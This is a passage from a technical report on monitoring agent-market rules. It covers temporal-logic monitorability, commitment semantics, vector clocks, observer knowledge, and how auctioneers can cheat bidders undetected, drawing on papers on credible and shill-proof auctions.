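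Bauer makes the same argument for the general rule that every request is eventually answered, and concludes that a liveness property without good prefixes is never monitorable. F award is also a liveness property, but it is monitorable because a single award satisfies it.

### What a deadline changes

Hoogendoorn and Gini's payment rule has this defect when the auction is still running, since it sets no time limit. Suppose the market's terms instead give the winner three time units to pay:

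G(award → F[0,3] payment)

If A awards the item at time 6, the payment is due by time 9. If time 9 passes without a payment, no later message can undo the violation. Every violation now shows in a finite part of the trace, which makes the rule a safety property.

| Time | Message | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | award to C | undecided |
| 8 | offer of another item | undecided |
| 10 | bid for the other item | false |

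The message at time 10 is unrelated to C's debt, but its time stamp proves that the deadline has passed. If no message had arrived after time 8, a monitor that reacts only to messages would still output "undecided" at time 50. Bollig describes this limitation for fault detectors that change state only when an event arrives, and notes that they may need timeouts. A market platform can solve the problem by writing a clock tick into the log at regular intervals.

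The theory also has to assume that time advances, so Bollig requires the time stamps of an infinite trace to grow without limit. Otherwise a trace could contain infinitely many messages, all before time 9, and the deadline would never pass. Real clocks rule this out, but time stamps written by the agents may not follow a real clock. A buyer could pay late, at time 12, and stamp the payment 8. The stamps therefore have to come from a clock that both parties trust.

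The record must also be complete. The verdict "false" at time 10 depends on the absence of a payment message, so if the platform lost the message, or C paid by bank transfer outside the market, the monitor wrongly reports that C failed to pay. By contrast, when G ¬bid(A) fails, the log contains the offending bid. Messages that arrive late only delay the verdict. If they can take up to one time unit to reach the monitor, it must wait until time 10 has passed to conclude that nothing was sent by time 9.

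If C pays on time, at time 8, this award is settled. Even with a deadline, the rule remains undecided while further awards are possible, because its formula covers every award in the market. An operator who wants a final "true" for each sale can run a separate monitor for each item, provided the platform guarantees that nobody awards an item twice.

More generally, Bollig proves that a formula of the form "always ψ" is monitorable if ψ refers only to the present and past, even if ψ contains time limits. For an auction with one award, the deadline rule is equivalent to a formula of this form, under which no message may arrive more than three time units after the award unless a payment came before that message. For timed formulas that also refer to the future, Bollig leaves open whether an algorithm can determine which are monitorable.

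### When the log is closed

A closed trace has no continuations to consider. The finite-trace definitions of the temporal operators make every formula true or false, including those that are not monitorable. The table compares the two readings of G(award → F payment).

| Last message | Verdict if the log ends here | Verdict if the log stays open |
|---|---|---|
| offer | true | undecided |
| bid by C | true | undecided |
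| award to C | false | undecided |
| payment by C | true | undecided |

The middle column shows why a monitor should not just apply the finite-trace reading after each message and publish the result. Such a monitor would report C in default at the moment of the award and withdraw the report two minutes later. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues require verdicts to be irrevocable and point out that ordinary finite automata do not meet this requirement.

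Closing the log can also change what a formula means. On an infinite trace, G F offer means that the seller keeps making offers forever. On a finite trace, it means only that the last message is an offer, because "eventually an offer" must hold at the last position too, and no position comes after it. The formula then gets a definite verdict, but on a property its author probably didn't intend to check.

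Somebody also has to decide when the log is complete. If an auction ends only with the payment, an auction without a payment never ends, and the finite-trace reading never applies to it. If the market's terms instead close every auction a day after the award, a checker can decide a payment rule that has no time limit, but only because the closing time acts as a deadline.

### Competing definitions of monitorability

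Researchers disagree about which rules to call monitorable. Aceto and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how much a monitor must guarantee under each definition, and they arrange the definitions by that guarantee. Each market rule in the table meets the guarantee in its row but not the one in the next row.

| Guarantee | Market rule |
|---|---|
| Sound: the monitor never outputs a wrong verdict. | After every award comes a payment. |
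| Informative: it also reaches a verdict on at least one trace. | An auction opens either with a single offer, which leads to an award, or with a standing offer, which the seller renews again and again. |
| Persistently informative: after any finite trace, a verdict is still possible. | The seller never bids, and somebody wins an item. |
| Partially complete: it detects every violation, or it detects every satisfaction. | The seller never bids. |
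| Complete: it detects every violation and every satisfaction. | Any sequence of messages is allowed. |

Soundness alone is not very useful, because a monitor that always outputs "undecided" is sound for every rule. But almost no rule has a monitor that is both sound and complete if, as Aceto and colleagues assume, a trace may end at any point or go on forever. In their proof, if the empty trace satisfies the rule, a complete monitor has to output "true" before the first message. Since it cannot change its verdict later, every trace must satisfy the rule. By the same argument, if the empty trace violates the rule, every trace must violate it. When all traces are infinite, a few more rules have sound and complete monitors, such as X bid.

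The definition in this report corresponds to the third row and goes back to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, though Aceto and colleagues find that readers can also take it to mean the second. Stricter authors accept only safety properties, or only some of them, and would reject the rule in the third row. They have a point, because the rule's monitor can detect a bid by the seller but can never establish that nobody will win. For a market operator, which definition a rule meets matters less than whether its monitor can detect the violation that worries them.

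Given a finished monitor, a program can easily check monitorability by looking for an undecided state from which no path leads to a true or false one. Building the monitor can take enormous memory, so theorists have looked for methods that need less. Bauer claims that memory polynomial in the length of the formula is enough, and that no method can be much simpler unless standard conjectures fail. Bollig's more recent notes confirm this lower bound for LTL but cite later work with an upper bound of exponential memory, so Bauer's polynomial upper bound may not be settled.

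### Combining rules

If two formulas are monitorable, so are their conjunction, their disjunction and their negations. Bauer proves this for the conjunction by taking any finite trace and extending it until the first formula has a verdict. If that verdict is false, the conjunction is false. If it is true, he extends the trace further until the second formula has a verdict, which is also the verdict on the conjunction. An operator can therefore combine monitorable rules into a long list that is still monitorable as a whole.

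The converse fails, with awkward consequences. Consider

G ¬bid(A) ∧ G(award → F payment)

A bid by the seller after any finite trace would make the whole formula false. This makes the formula monitorable by definition, even though its second half is not and its monitor will never report an unpaid award. Because one simple prohibition is enough to make a whole rulebook monitorable in this sense, operators should test each rule separately.

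### Monitoring part of a rule

Ferrando and Cardoso argue against the common practice of discarding rules that are not monitorable, because a monitor could still check parts of them. They add a fourth verdict, "give up", for traces after which no final verdict is possible. A program adds this verdict to a finished monitor by relabeling every undecided state from which no true or false state is reachable. When the monitor reaches a relabeled state, it can stop and free its memory, and the operator learns that the rule needs another kind of check.

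Ciccone and colleagues supply the theory behind this approach. For any rule, they take the narrowest safety property that includes every trace satisfying the rule, and the broadest co-safety property that includes only such traces. The safety property has the same bad prefixes as the rule, and the co-safety property has the same good prefixes, so monitoring both gives every verdict that a monitor for the original rule could reach.

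The rule about single and standing offers illustrates this. It adapts a formula that both papers use:

(single ∧ F award) ∨ (standing ∧ G F renewal)

Its safety approximation is single ∨ standing, and its co-safety approximation is single ∧ F award.

| Messages so far | Safety approximation | Co-safety approximation | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| bid | false | false | false |
| single offer | true | undecided | undecided, but can no longer become false |
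| single offer, bid, award | true | true | true |
| standing offer | true | false | give up |

Ciccone and colleagues use six verdicts. The two missing from the table are plain "undecided" and "undecided, but can no longer become true". The second applies to the combined rule on seller bids and payments from its first message until the seller bids. From this verdict, the operator can tell that a clean record will never prove that everybody paid.

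Partial monitoring does not help with the bare payment rule, though. Every finite trace is an ugly prefix for G(award → F payment), so the monitor stops before reading any of the trace. Ferrando and Cardoso get the same result for a rule that an inspection robot must keep returning to a certain tank.

Assumptions about the system can also make an unmonitorable rule monitorable, as Ferrando and Cardoso note. In a market, the operator can make such an assumption true. Suppose the platform allows one award per item, may announce a default while the item is unpaid, and records no transfer after that announcement as payment for the item. A payment then makes the rule true for that item, and a default announcement makes it false. The monitor needs no fixed deadline, but the buyer depends on the platform to judge when to declare a default.

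## Public commitments and private intentions

The formula G(award → F payment) describes a sale in which nothing goes wrong. If the item turns out to be damaged and the seller waives the payment, the formula is false when the log closes, although neither party has a complaint. To handle such cases, the rules must define how each message changes the agents' obligations to each other. The two main approaches are mentalistic semantics, which defines a message by the sender's beliefs and intentions, and social semantics, which defines it by its public effect, such as the debt that arises when a bidder accepts a price.

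### Messages defined by the sender's beliefs

The best-known early agent communication languages were mentalistic. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, describe two of them. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) assumes that every agent keeps a knowledge base. An agent may "tell" another only what its own knowledge base contains, and the receiver adds that content to its own. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later published a language with a firmer basis in logic. Under its definition, an agent that "informs" another of φ must believe φ, intend the receiver to believe φ, and not think that the receiver already does. A seller who repeats an agreed price to close a deal therefore violates the last condition.

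*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) explains what checking such definitions would require. An agent conforms to a language if its program respects the language's semantics whenever it sends a message. If "inform φ" requires the sender to believe φ, this requirement is a specification of the sender's program, and checking it is ordinary program verification. But nobody knew how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs to an arbitrary program. A seller's program may consist of a few variables and a loop, and FIPA's definition does not determine which values of those variables amount to a belief that the item is genuine.

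Even a precise definition of belief would not help an outsider who cannot look inside the program. Chopra and Singh give the example of a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it does not. The merchant may have been sincere but wrong, may have lied, or may have been unsure and said Wednesday to get the sale. The messages are the same in all three cases, so the customer could distinguish them only by auditing the merchant's databases, which rarely happens in business. Singh concludes, here and in his earlier work, that a standard for communication between independent agents needs public meanings, because otherwise nobody can establish who broke the standard.

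### The best case for mentalistic semantics

Mentalistic definitions work well when the agents' code is available and written in a suitable language. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, accept that there is no general way to attribute mental states to programs, and instead define the meaning of messages for one agent programming language. If a language stores an agent's beliefs as an explicit list, we can check whether the agent believes φ by inspecting the list. An agent built on a large language model has no such list. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) automate the check with a model checker, for agents written in a language with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The result covers every possible run of the agents, which a log of messages cannot do.

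Wooldridge's own solution replaces belief with a definition of knowledge that applies to any program. Two situations look the same to an agent if its program is at the same point with the same values in memory. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation that looks the same to it as the current one. Suppose a seller's program has a variable that equals 6 only when the highest bid so far is 6. The program then knows the highest bid whenever the variable equals 6. If a bug sometimes leaves the variable at 6 after a bid of 7, the program no longer knows the highest bid when the variable equals 6, even in runs where 6 is correct.

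Proving that an agent conforms to Wooldridge's definition requires the programs of all the agents in the system. A trace can still show some violations, because an agent cannot know something false. If the seller informs C that nobody has bid more than 6, and the log contains an earlier bid of 7, the seller violated the definition. The same log doesn't show whether the seller violated FIPA's definition, since the seller may have believed the statement. A true statement doesn't show whether the seller complied with either definition, because it could have been a guess.

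Wooldridge treats promises in the same way. When an agent commits to an action, it must carry the information that it will perform the action in time. A buyer that promises to pay without this information, and then pays anyway, breaks the semantics of the language but keeps its promise, which is a strange result for a seller who only wants the money.

The mentalistic side is right, however, that people often care about sincerity. A customer would rather deal with a merchant who makes honest mistakes than with one who invents delivery dates, even if both deliver late equally often. Chopra and Singh also grant that beliefs and intentions are suitable concepts for designing an agent, but they object to using them as the standard by which other agents judge its messages.

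### Which information allows which check

| Information available | What one can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' programs, and a semantics that applies to programs | whether an agent complies in every possible run | The buyer's program always pays after winning. |
| The messages, and rules about public facts | whether an agent complied in one run | The buyer paid for item 1. |
| The rules alone | what follows if every agent complies | No two buyers ever owe money for the same item. |

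Applying FIPA's definition of "inform" requires the information in the first row, which is not available in an open market. Rules about public facts suit the second row, and they are the only rules an outsider can apply to a stranger's agent.

Checking the rules alone can expose a badly designed market before it opens, but it gives no information about any particular agent. Hoogendoorn and Gini's four auction rules would fail such a check because the agents can obey all four and still sell the item to a late bidder.

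### Commitments and their six operations

Social semantics relies on conventions that make one act count as another. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, give the example of a letter whose wording counts as an offer within some institution. The convention also determines who has the power to use it. In an auction, "C has won" creates obligations if the seller sends it and has no effect if C does. Artikis and Pitt distinguish brute facts, such as who physically holds an item, from institutional facts, such as who owns it. Message logs are good evidence of the institutional facts that messages create, but a brute fact such as the arrival of a parcel needs other evidence.

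The central institutional fact in this approach is the commitment, a publicly recorded obligation of one agent to another. Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, write it as C(x, y, G, p), which means that debtor x owes it to creditor y to bring about condition p in context G. The context is usually the market itself, and it can settle disputes between the two agents. Chopra and Singh note that the context for eBay auctions is eBay, which may suspend a winning bidder that does not pay.

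Agents create and change commitments through six operations, each with a fixed message pattern.

| Operation | Performed by | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| create | debtor | one, to the creditor | The commitment exists. |
| discharge | debtor | one, to the creditor | The condition is met and the commitment ends. |
| cancel | debtor | one | The debtor revokes the commitment, which may create another one in its place. |
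| release | creditor or context | one | The commitment ends, and the debtor has neither met nor broken it. |
| delegate | debtor or context | two, to the creditor and the new debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor. |
| assign | creditor or context | two, to the debtor and the new creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor. |

Assignment can go wrong when messages cross. If A assigns B's debt to D while B's payment to A is already on its way, A must forward the payment to D, which brings the number of messages to three.

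The delegation pattern requires that the new debtor be informed, but not that it consent. Venkatraman and Singh leave it to each protocol to determine when an agent may perform an operation. Sellers would presumably avoid a market that let buyers delegate their debts to anyone. The protocol also governs cancellation, so whether a buyer breaks a rule by withdrawing a bid depends on whether the protocol allows it. A protocol that allows withdrawal may require a penalty payment in return.

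With these operations, the payment rule can take the waived payment into account. For a commitment c that can only end by discharge or release, the rule is

G(create(c) → F(discharge(c) ∨ release(c)))

If the seller waives the payment, the release makes the formula true. But as with the original payment rule, an unpaid debt can count as a violation only if there is a deadline or the log closes.

### The fish market

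Venkatraman and Singh's main example is a fish auction. The auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder answers Yes or No. Silence counts as No. If exactly one bidder says Yes, that bidder gets the fish. Otherwise, the auctioneer announces a new price, lower if nobody said Yes and higher if several did, and the bidders answer again.

The messages have the following effects on commitments:

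- By announcing a price, the auctioneer commits to selling at that price if exactly one bidder says Yes.
- By saying Yes, a bidder commits to paying the price if it gets the fish.
- "No" creates no commitment and only helps to count the bids.
- A second Yes releases the auctioneer from selling at the announced price.
- Spoiled fish release the bidder from paying.

The auctioneer's announcement is a metacommitment, a commitment about other commitments. If only one bidder says Yes, the auctioneer must create a second commitment, to deliver the fish to that bidder, and then fulfil it. The auctioneer can break the protocol either by never making the second commitment or by making it and not delivering. A protocol consists of such metacommitments and a list that assigns operations to message types.

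None of these commitments requires the auctioneer to raise or lower the price sensibly. The auctioneer could raise it after everybody has said No without breaking any commitment, though doing so would be foolish. Venkatraman and Singh deliberately regulate only what agents owe one another. This keeps the rules short and admits agents whose designers cannot show that the agents act rationally.

Commitments can also leave the order of events open. In Chopra and Singh's later notation, C(B, A, fish, 40) means that B will pay A 40 if B gets the fish. The commitment becomes unconditional once B has the fish, but B can discharge it by paying either before or after the fish arrive. Under a temporal rule that requires every payment to follow a delivery, B's early payment would count as a violation, even though A has no grounds for complaint.

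### Ordering messages without a shared clock

A platform that relays every message can simply number them. Venkatraman and Singh want to do without a central relay, so each agent keeps its own log, and the agents' clocks may disagree. They use vector clocks, which order events by whether information could have passed from one to the other:

1. Each agent keeps a list of numbers, one for every agent, and all of them start at zero.
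2. When an agent sends a message, it adds 1 to its own number and attaches the whole list to the message.
3. When an agent receives a message, it compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger number in each position, and then adds 1 to its own number.

The table shows a run with auctioneer A and two bidders, called B and C here. Each list gives the numbers for A, B and C, in that order.

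| Message | Sender and receiver | Content | List when sent | Receiver's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | price 50 | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 0] |
| 2 | A to C | price 50 | [2, 0, 0] | [2, 0, 1] |
| 3 | B to A | No | [1, 2, 0] | [3, 2, 0] |
| 4 | C to A | No | [2, 0, 2] | [4, 2, 2] |
| 5 | A to B | price 40 | [5, 2, 2] | [5, 3, 2] |
| 6 | A to C | price 40 | [6, 2, 2] | [6, 2, 3] |
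| 7 | B to A | Yes | [5, 4, 2] | [7, 4, 2] |

A then sends the fish to B, and B sends the money.

One message comes before another if no number in its list is larger than the corresponding number in the other list and at least one is smaller. C's No, with [2, 0, 2], therefore comes before B's Yes, with [5, 4, 2]. B never received C's message, but the information reached B through A's new price. B's No has the list [1, 2, 0], and C's has [2, 0, 2]. The first number is smaller in B's list and the second is smaller in C's, so neither message comes before the other, and neither bidder could have reacted to the other's No.

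The result is a partial order, so some pairs of messages are unordered. A's log contains all seven messages, including some unordered pairs. B's log contains only messages 1, 3, 5 and 7, which happen to form a single sequence. An order between two messages shows only that the first could have influenced the second. Establishing that it did would require looking inside the agent.

Vector clocks count events and do not measure time, so they can show that B's payment came after the delivery, but not that it came within three days.

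### When one agent's log is enough

Venkatraman and Singh prove five results about these logs. In plain terms, they are:

1. The creditor of a commitment sees both the message that creates it and the message that ends it.
2. The message that creates a commitment comes before the one that finally settles it, even if the commitment has meanwhile passed to other agents.
3. A checker can work directly on the partial order and does not have to try every sequence that is compatible with it.
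4. A check of one agent's log gives the same verdict as a check of all messages, provided the agent sees every commitment that the rule mentions.
5. The same is true of the pooled logs of several agents, provided that together they see every commitment that the rule mentions.

Venkatraman and Singh designed the message patterns so that the first two results follow from them. They also let the context release a debtor with a single message, and in that case the first result holds only if the message goes to the creditor.

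The third result saves a great deal of computation. If ten bidders answer independently, their messages can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Venkatraman and Singh write their rules in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic for branching structures, and represent unordered messages as separate branches. The branches are all part of the same run, so the checker only needs to find the payment on one of them, although the original rule requires it on every branch.

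An individual trader needs the fourth result. Suppose B says Yes, gets the fish and does not pay. Because A is the creditor of B's commitment, A's own log contains B's Yes and the delivery but no payment. Once the payment is overdue, A can establish the breach alone.

Now suppose B says Yes at 40 and gets no fish. Assume that the fish are fresh and the auction has closed.

| C's answer at 40 | B's log | A's commitment to sell to B |
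|---|---|---|
| No | price 40, Yes, no fish | broken |
| Yes | price 40, Yes, no fish | released by the second Yes |

B's log is the same in both cases, so B cannot ordinarily tell whether A broke its commitment, and an auctioneer could exploit this. The condition of the fourth result fails because, although B is the creditor, the rule also mentions C's bid, which B does not see.

By the fifth result, B and C can decide the case if they pool their logs, which together contain every bid. In a traditional fish market, they don't need to exchange logs, because bidders shout their bids and anyone who hears them all can do the check.

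Pooling logs becomes harder with more bidders. To show that A broke its commitment, B needs the logs of all the other bidders, since any one of them might have said Yes. One other Yes is enough to clear A, so it would be practical to let A produce that evidence. Markets could require an auctioneer who refuses to sell after a Yes to show a second Yes, signed by its sender. B could then check the refusal without asking the other bidders, although a friend of the auctioneer might supply the second Yes.

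Agents that may have to pool evidence should keep their full logs. Venkatraman and Singh note that an agent can keep the check small by deleting settled commitments from its model. That is fine for the agent's own claims, but B may need C's settled bid in a later dispute.

In later work on commitment protocols, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015) also let each participant keep a local view of the commitments. They still described compliance verification as inadequately studied.

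### What the results assume

The proofs assume that every message arrives and that agents do not forge timestamps. Without the first assumption, a debt would look unpaid if the payment message were lost.

Honest timestamps matter because the agents themselves maintain the vector clocks. In the run above, A's list is [7, 4, 2] after it receives B's Yes. Suppose A then tries to back out of the sale by sending B a new price of 60. The honest list for this message is [8, 4, 2], which places it after B's Yes. If A attaches [7, 2, 2] instead, neither message comes before the other in the vector-clock order, and it looks as if A changed the price before it heard from B. Chopra and Singh treat a changed offer as the cancellation of one commitment and the creation of another, so the forged list could make a breach look like a timely cancellation. Venkatraman and Singh leave agents that fake messages,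 or deny having received them, to future work.

A third assumption, which Venkatraman and Singh make about the discharge operation, is that an agent reports a condition as met only when it is true. In the later notation, too, an agent's declaration that it has paid is enough to make "paid" true. If B falsely declares a payment, the log still shows the debt as discharged. A market can avoid relying on B's word by having the payment service send the message instead.

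The method is also partly intrusive. Venkatraman and Singh place a proxy, an intermediate program, between each agent and the rest of the system. The proxy interferes with the run so that agents take turns correctly and, for example, do not bid before there is a price. Vector clocks require every agent to attach a list to its messages. A platform with a complete log needs neither, because it can order the messages itself and report a premature bid afterwards, but the agents then depend on the platform to keep an honest log.

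If these assumptions hold, a broken commitment proves that something is wrong with the agents, but a run without violations does not prove that they will always comply.

### Broken promises and lies

Accusations against a trading agent differ in how much evidence they need.

| Accusation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The merchant broke its promise to deliver by Wednesday. | the message that created the commitment, any later release or cancellation, and a trusted record of deliveries up to the deadline |
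| The merchant's statement that the parcel had left the warehouse was false. | the message and a trusted record of when the parcel left |
| The merchant lied about the parcel. | the above, and evidence that the merchant believed the statement to be false |
| The merchant meant to deceive the customer. | evidence of what the merchant wanted the customer to believe |

An observer with the right messages and records can establish the first two. The last two concern the merchant's state of mind, or a program's equivalent, and a log of messages can at most make them more or less plausible. If a seller promises the same unique painting to three buyers within a minute, it cannot keep all three promises. The seller may be committing fraud, or its stock database may be faulty. An investigator would have to examine the seller's program and data to tell which.

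A market can partly avoid the need to prove intent if it attaches a commitment to statements of fact. A merchant that says a parcel has left the warehouse then guarantees that it has, and owes compensation if it has not. The customer only has to show that the statement was false. However, an honest mistake costs the merchant as much as a lie, so careful merchants may withhold information they are unsure about, even when customers would find it useful. The market could instead set moderate compensation for every false statement and reserve heavier penalties for proven lies. It would then need the merchant's internal records only when someone seeks the heavier penalty.

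## Cheating that a partial observer cannot see

An auctioneer can cheat a bidder without hiding anything from the platform's log, as long as the bidder's own messages look the same as they would in an honest auction. In the fish market, B could not tell a broken commitment from a lawful refusal because C's answer was missing from B's log. Whether anyone can detect such a fault depends on what each observer sees and which other runs would have looked the same to that observer.

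### What an observer knows

An observation function deletes from a trace whatever a given observer cannot see. In Bollig's definition, each observer can see some of the atomic propositions, and the function removes the rest from every event. An event that the observer cannot see at all can either leave a blank or disappear from the trace. The table applies both versions to buyer B in the small auction with bids of 5 and 6, assuming that the seller announces the result only to the winner.

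| Event | B's record with blanks | B's record without blanks |
|---|---|---|
| offer to B and C | offer | offer |
| bid by B, price 5 | bid by B, price 5 | bid by B, price 5 |
| bid by C, price 6 | blank | |
| award to C | blank | |
| payment by C | blank | |

When unseen events appear as blanks, B can count them. Bollig mostly uses this version. An ordinary sealed-bid auction is closer to the last column, unless the platform numbers all its messages in one sequence, which lets B count the missing ones from gaps in the numbers.

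Two runs look the same to B if the observation function turns them into the same record. B knows a statement if it is true in every possible run that looks the same to B so far. This resembles Wooldridge's definition of knowledge, with a record of messages in place of a program's memory. For a rule φ, it gives these verdicts:

- false if every run compatible with B's observations breaks φ;
- true if every such run satisfies φ;
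- undecided otherwise.

The three-valued verdicts for unfinished traces are the special case where the observer sees every message and considers every continuation possible. A partial observer is also uncertain about which messages have already been sent, so a verdict can stay undecided even after the log closes.

The verdicts also depend on which runs count as possible. Bollig assumes a model of the system that defines them. An open market has no such model, so the possible runs must include every sequence of messages that the platform can carry, including dishonest ones. If the observer assumed that the seller always follows the rules, the verdict on the seller would be "true" before the first message.

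### Diagnosable faults and opaque secrets

A system is diagnosable for an observer if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. With K_B for "B knows" and O for "once", the condition is

G(fault → F K_B O fault)

In one of Bollig's examples, the observer sees a signal p at every step as long as there is no fault. A fault can occur at any step without changing the signal at that step. The observer then sees p once more, and r at every step after that. Runs without a fault never contain r, so the observer knows about the fault two steps after it occurs.

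If p could continue for any length of time before r appears, the system would still be diagnosable, but there would be no limit on how long it takes to detect the fault. Bollig therefore also defines diagnosability with a fixed delay of D steps. A system fails this stricter test exactly when two of its runs look the same until D steps after a fault in one, and the other has had no fault by then. A program can search for such a pair in polynomial time.

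Opacity is the opposite guarantee. A secret is opaque to B if B never knows, in any run, that it has occurred:

G ¬K_B O secret

In Bollig's example, the observer sees p forever, whether or not the secret event occurs at one of the steps, so it cannot tell a run with the secret from one without it.

An observer can sometimes detect a fault only because the record keeps a blank for each step at which it sees nothing. In another of Bollig's examples, the observer sees nothing at the step where the fault occurs and p at every other step. The blank reveals the fault at once. If the record omitted that step, the observer would see only a row of p's, as in a faultless run, and the fault would be opaque.

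Some faults are neither diagnosable nor opaque. Suppose a buyer wins a second-price (Vickrey) auction with a bid of 100, and the seller charges more than the second-highest bid. If the price is 101, the buyer knows something is wrong, since the second-highest bid cannot exceed the buyer's own. If the price is 95, the buyer may never detect the overcharge.

In a sealed-bid auction, losing bids should be opaque to the other bidders, and overcharging should be diagnosable. These aims conflict in a second-price auction because the correct price is one of the secret bids.

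### A second-highest bid that nobody made

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies auctioneers who communicate with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. Each bidder observes its own exchange with the auctioneer, whether it wins, and what it pays. This observation has an innocent explanation if an auctioneer who followed the rules could have produced it had the rival bidders held other values. A deviation from the rules is safe if it always leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation, which in the terms used above means that no bidder's verdict on the auctioneer ever becomes false.

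Suppose C bids 100 and B bids 60 in a second-price auction run by seller A. C should pay 60, but A tells C that the second-highest bid was 95, so C pays 95.

| Observer | What it sees | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| B | its own bid of 60, and that it lost | Somebody bid more than 60. |
| C | its own bid of 100, and that it won at a price of 95 | Somebody else bid 95. |
| a monitor of all messages | bids of 60 and 100, and a price of 95 | none |

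Neither bidder can object, and A has gained 35. The monitor needs only the rule that the price equals the highest bid among the other bidders. In the notation of the earlier auction rules, with charge(s, b, i, p) for "seller s charges b the price p for item i", the rule is

charge(s, b, i, p) @ t ⇒ ∃t′ < t ∃c ≠ b: bid(c, i, p) @ t′ ∧ ¬∃t″ < t ∃d ≠ b ∃q > p: bid(d, i, q) @ t″

Here the first half is false, because nobody bid 95.

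This happens in practice. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer, who had bid by mail, his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

If B and C are the only bidders, the two innocent explanations in the table are incompatible, because C's explanation requires B to have bid 95. B and C could then expose A by sharing what they know. If there might be a third bidder, that bidder could have bid 95, so B and C could not expose A this way. Akbarpour and Li show more generally that in second-price auctions, if even one bidder will not share information, the auctioneer can profit by misrepresenting that bidder's behaviour.

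### A bidder who belongs to the seller

Now suppose that A registers a second account, D, and uses it to bid 95 instead of inventing a bid. The log contains bids of 60, 100 and 95, an award to C and a price of 95. The price rule is true, and the rule that the seller never bids, G ¬bid(A), is also true because the bid came from D.

If D had no connection to A and happened to bid 95, the log would be the same, so even a monitor that reads every message cannot detect the connection. Such a monitor also has an observation function, which deletes the information about who is using each name. A better formula cannot recover that information, so the market would need other evidence, such as D's identity documents or bank account.

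A shill bid is a bid that a seller submits under another name to raise the price. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) reports that eBay forbids shill bids and monitors bidding patterns to detect them, and cites an estimate that nearly 10% of all bidders on eBay Motors are shills. Some auction houses openly do something similar. Akbarpour and Li note that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out bids that nobody has made, known as chandelier bids.

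The trick works reliably only if A knows C's bid before D bids. If D bids 95 without knowing that C has bid only 90, D wins and A is left with the item. Several of the remedies below depend on keeping the seller from learning C's bid that early.

### The auction trilemma

Another way to deal with undetectable cheating is to make it unprofitable. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if no safe deviation increases the auctioneer's expected revenue. They compare credibility with two other desirable properties. An auction is static if each bidder acts only once, without learning what the others did. An auction is strategy-proof if bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the other bidders do.

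| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| second-price | yes | yes | no |
| first-price | yes | no | yes |
| ascending | no | yes | yes |

Their trilemma is that no optimal auction has all three properties, where "optimal" means that the auction earns the highest expected revenue possible with voluntary participation. The result rests on the following assumptions:

- Each bidder has a private value for the item, and the values are independent draws from the same distribution.
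- The distribution is regular. If F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v, and f is the density, then v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) increases with v.
- Only the winner pays.
- The auctioneer wants revenue and does not value the item itself.
- The auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately.

Under these assumptions, the first-price auction is essentially the only optimal auction that is both static and credible. If the same bid could lead to a price of 60 or 95, depending on the other bids, the auctioneer would always charge 95, so a static auction is credible only if the winner's own bid fixes the price.

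The ascending auction is credible for a different reason. Suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 120. The expression in the regularity condition is then v − (120 − v) = 2v − 120. This is zero at 60, so the optimal reserve price, the lowest price at which the auctioneer should sell, is 60. B drops out at 60, and C is still in. The auctioneer could pretend that B is still bidding and push C up to 95. But it knows only that C's value is at least 60, so it puts the probability that C would accept 95 at 25/60. Insisting on 95 therefore brings in 95 × 25/60 ≈ 40 on average, while stopping brings in a certain 60. C would in fact have paid 95, but the auctioneer cannot know that, whereas in the second-price auction it had already read C's bid of 100.

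If the reserve price is too low, the auctioneer again has an incentive to cheat. With a reserve of 20 and B dropping out at 30, the auctioneer gets 30 by stopping but an expected 60 × 60/90 = 40 by pushing C to 60. Akbarpour and Li say the ascending auction is credible because it is optimal. Their proof that it is the only credible and strategy-proof optimal auction also assumes a finite set of possible values and excludes procedures with unnecessary steps.

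### Credible auctions with other motives

Credibility removes a motive for cheating but leaves the opportunity. If C bids 100 and B bids 60 in a first-price auction, the auctioneer could still award the item to B at 60, and C would assume that somebody had bid more. The theory rules this out because an auctioneer who keeps the whole price would lose 40 by doing it.

An auctioneer who works for the seller on a 10% commission would lose only 4 in commission. If B values the item at 70, B gains 10 by winning at 60, so any bribe between 4 and 10 leaves B and the auctioneer better off and the seller and C worse off. A monitor with all the bids would detect the violation at once, because the item did not go to the highest bidder. Complete logs are therefore worth keeping in credible auctions too.

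In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show that the first-price auction loses its credibility when the seller's cost (how much the item is worth to the seller) is private. In their example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2, with equal probability. A seller with cost 0 should tell both bidders that the reserve price is 1, and a seller with cost 0.7 should tell both that it is 2. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. The seller can then raise its expected revenue from 5/3 ≈ 1.67 to 11/6 ≈ 1.83 by telling the second bidder that the reserve is 2. With probability 1/2 the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bidder's 5/3.

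Neither bidder can detect this, since each hears a reserve price that some honest seller would have announced. Bidders who anticipate the trick will bid less, so the seller is worse off because it cannot prove its honesty. Banchio and colleagues find that the ascending auction remains credible in this setting, and that announcing the reserve publicly restores the credibility of the first-price auction. A monitor that sees all messages could easily check that every bidder receives the same reserve price.

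### Public broadcast and sealed commitments

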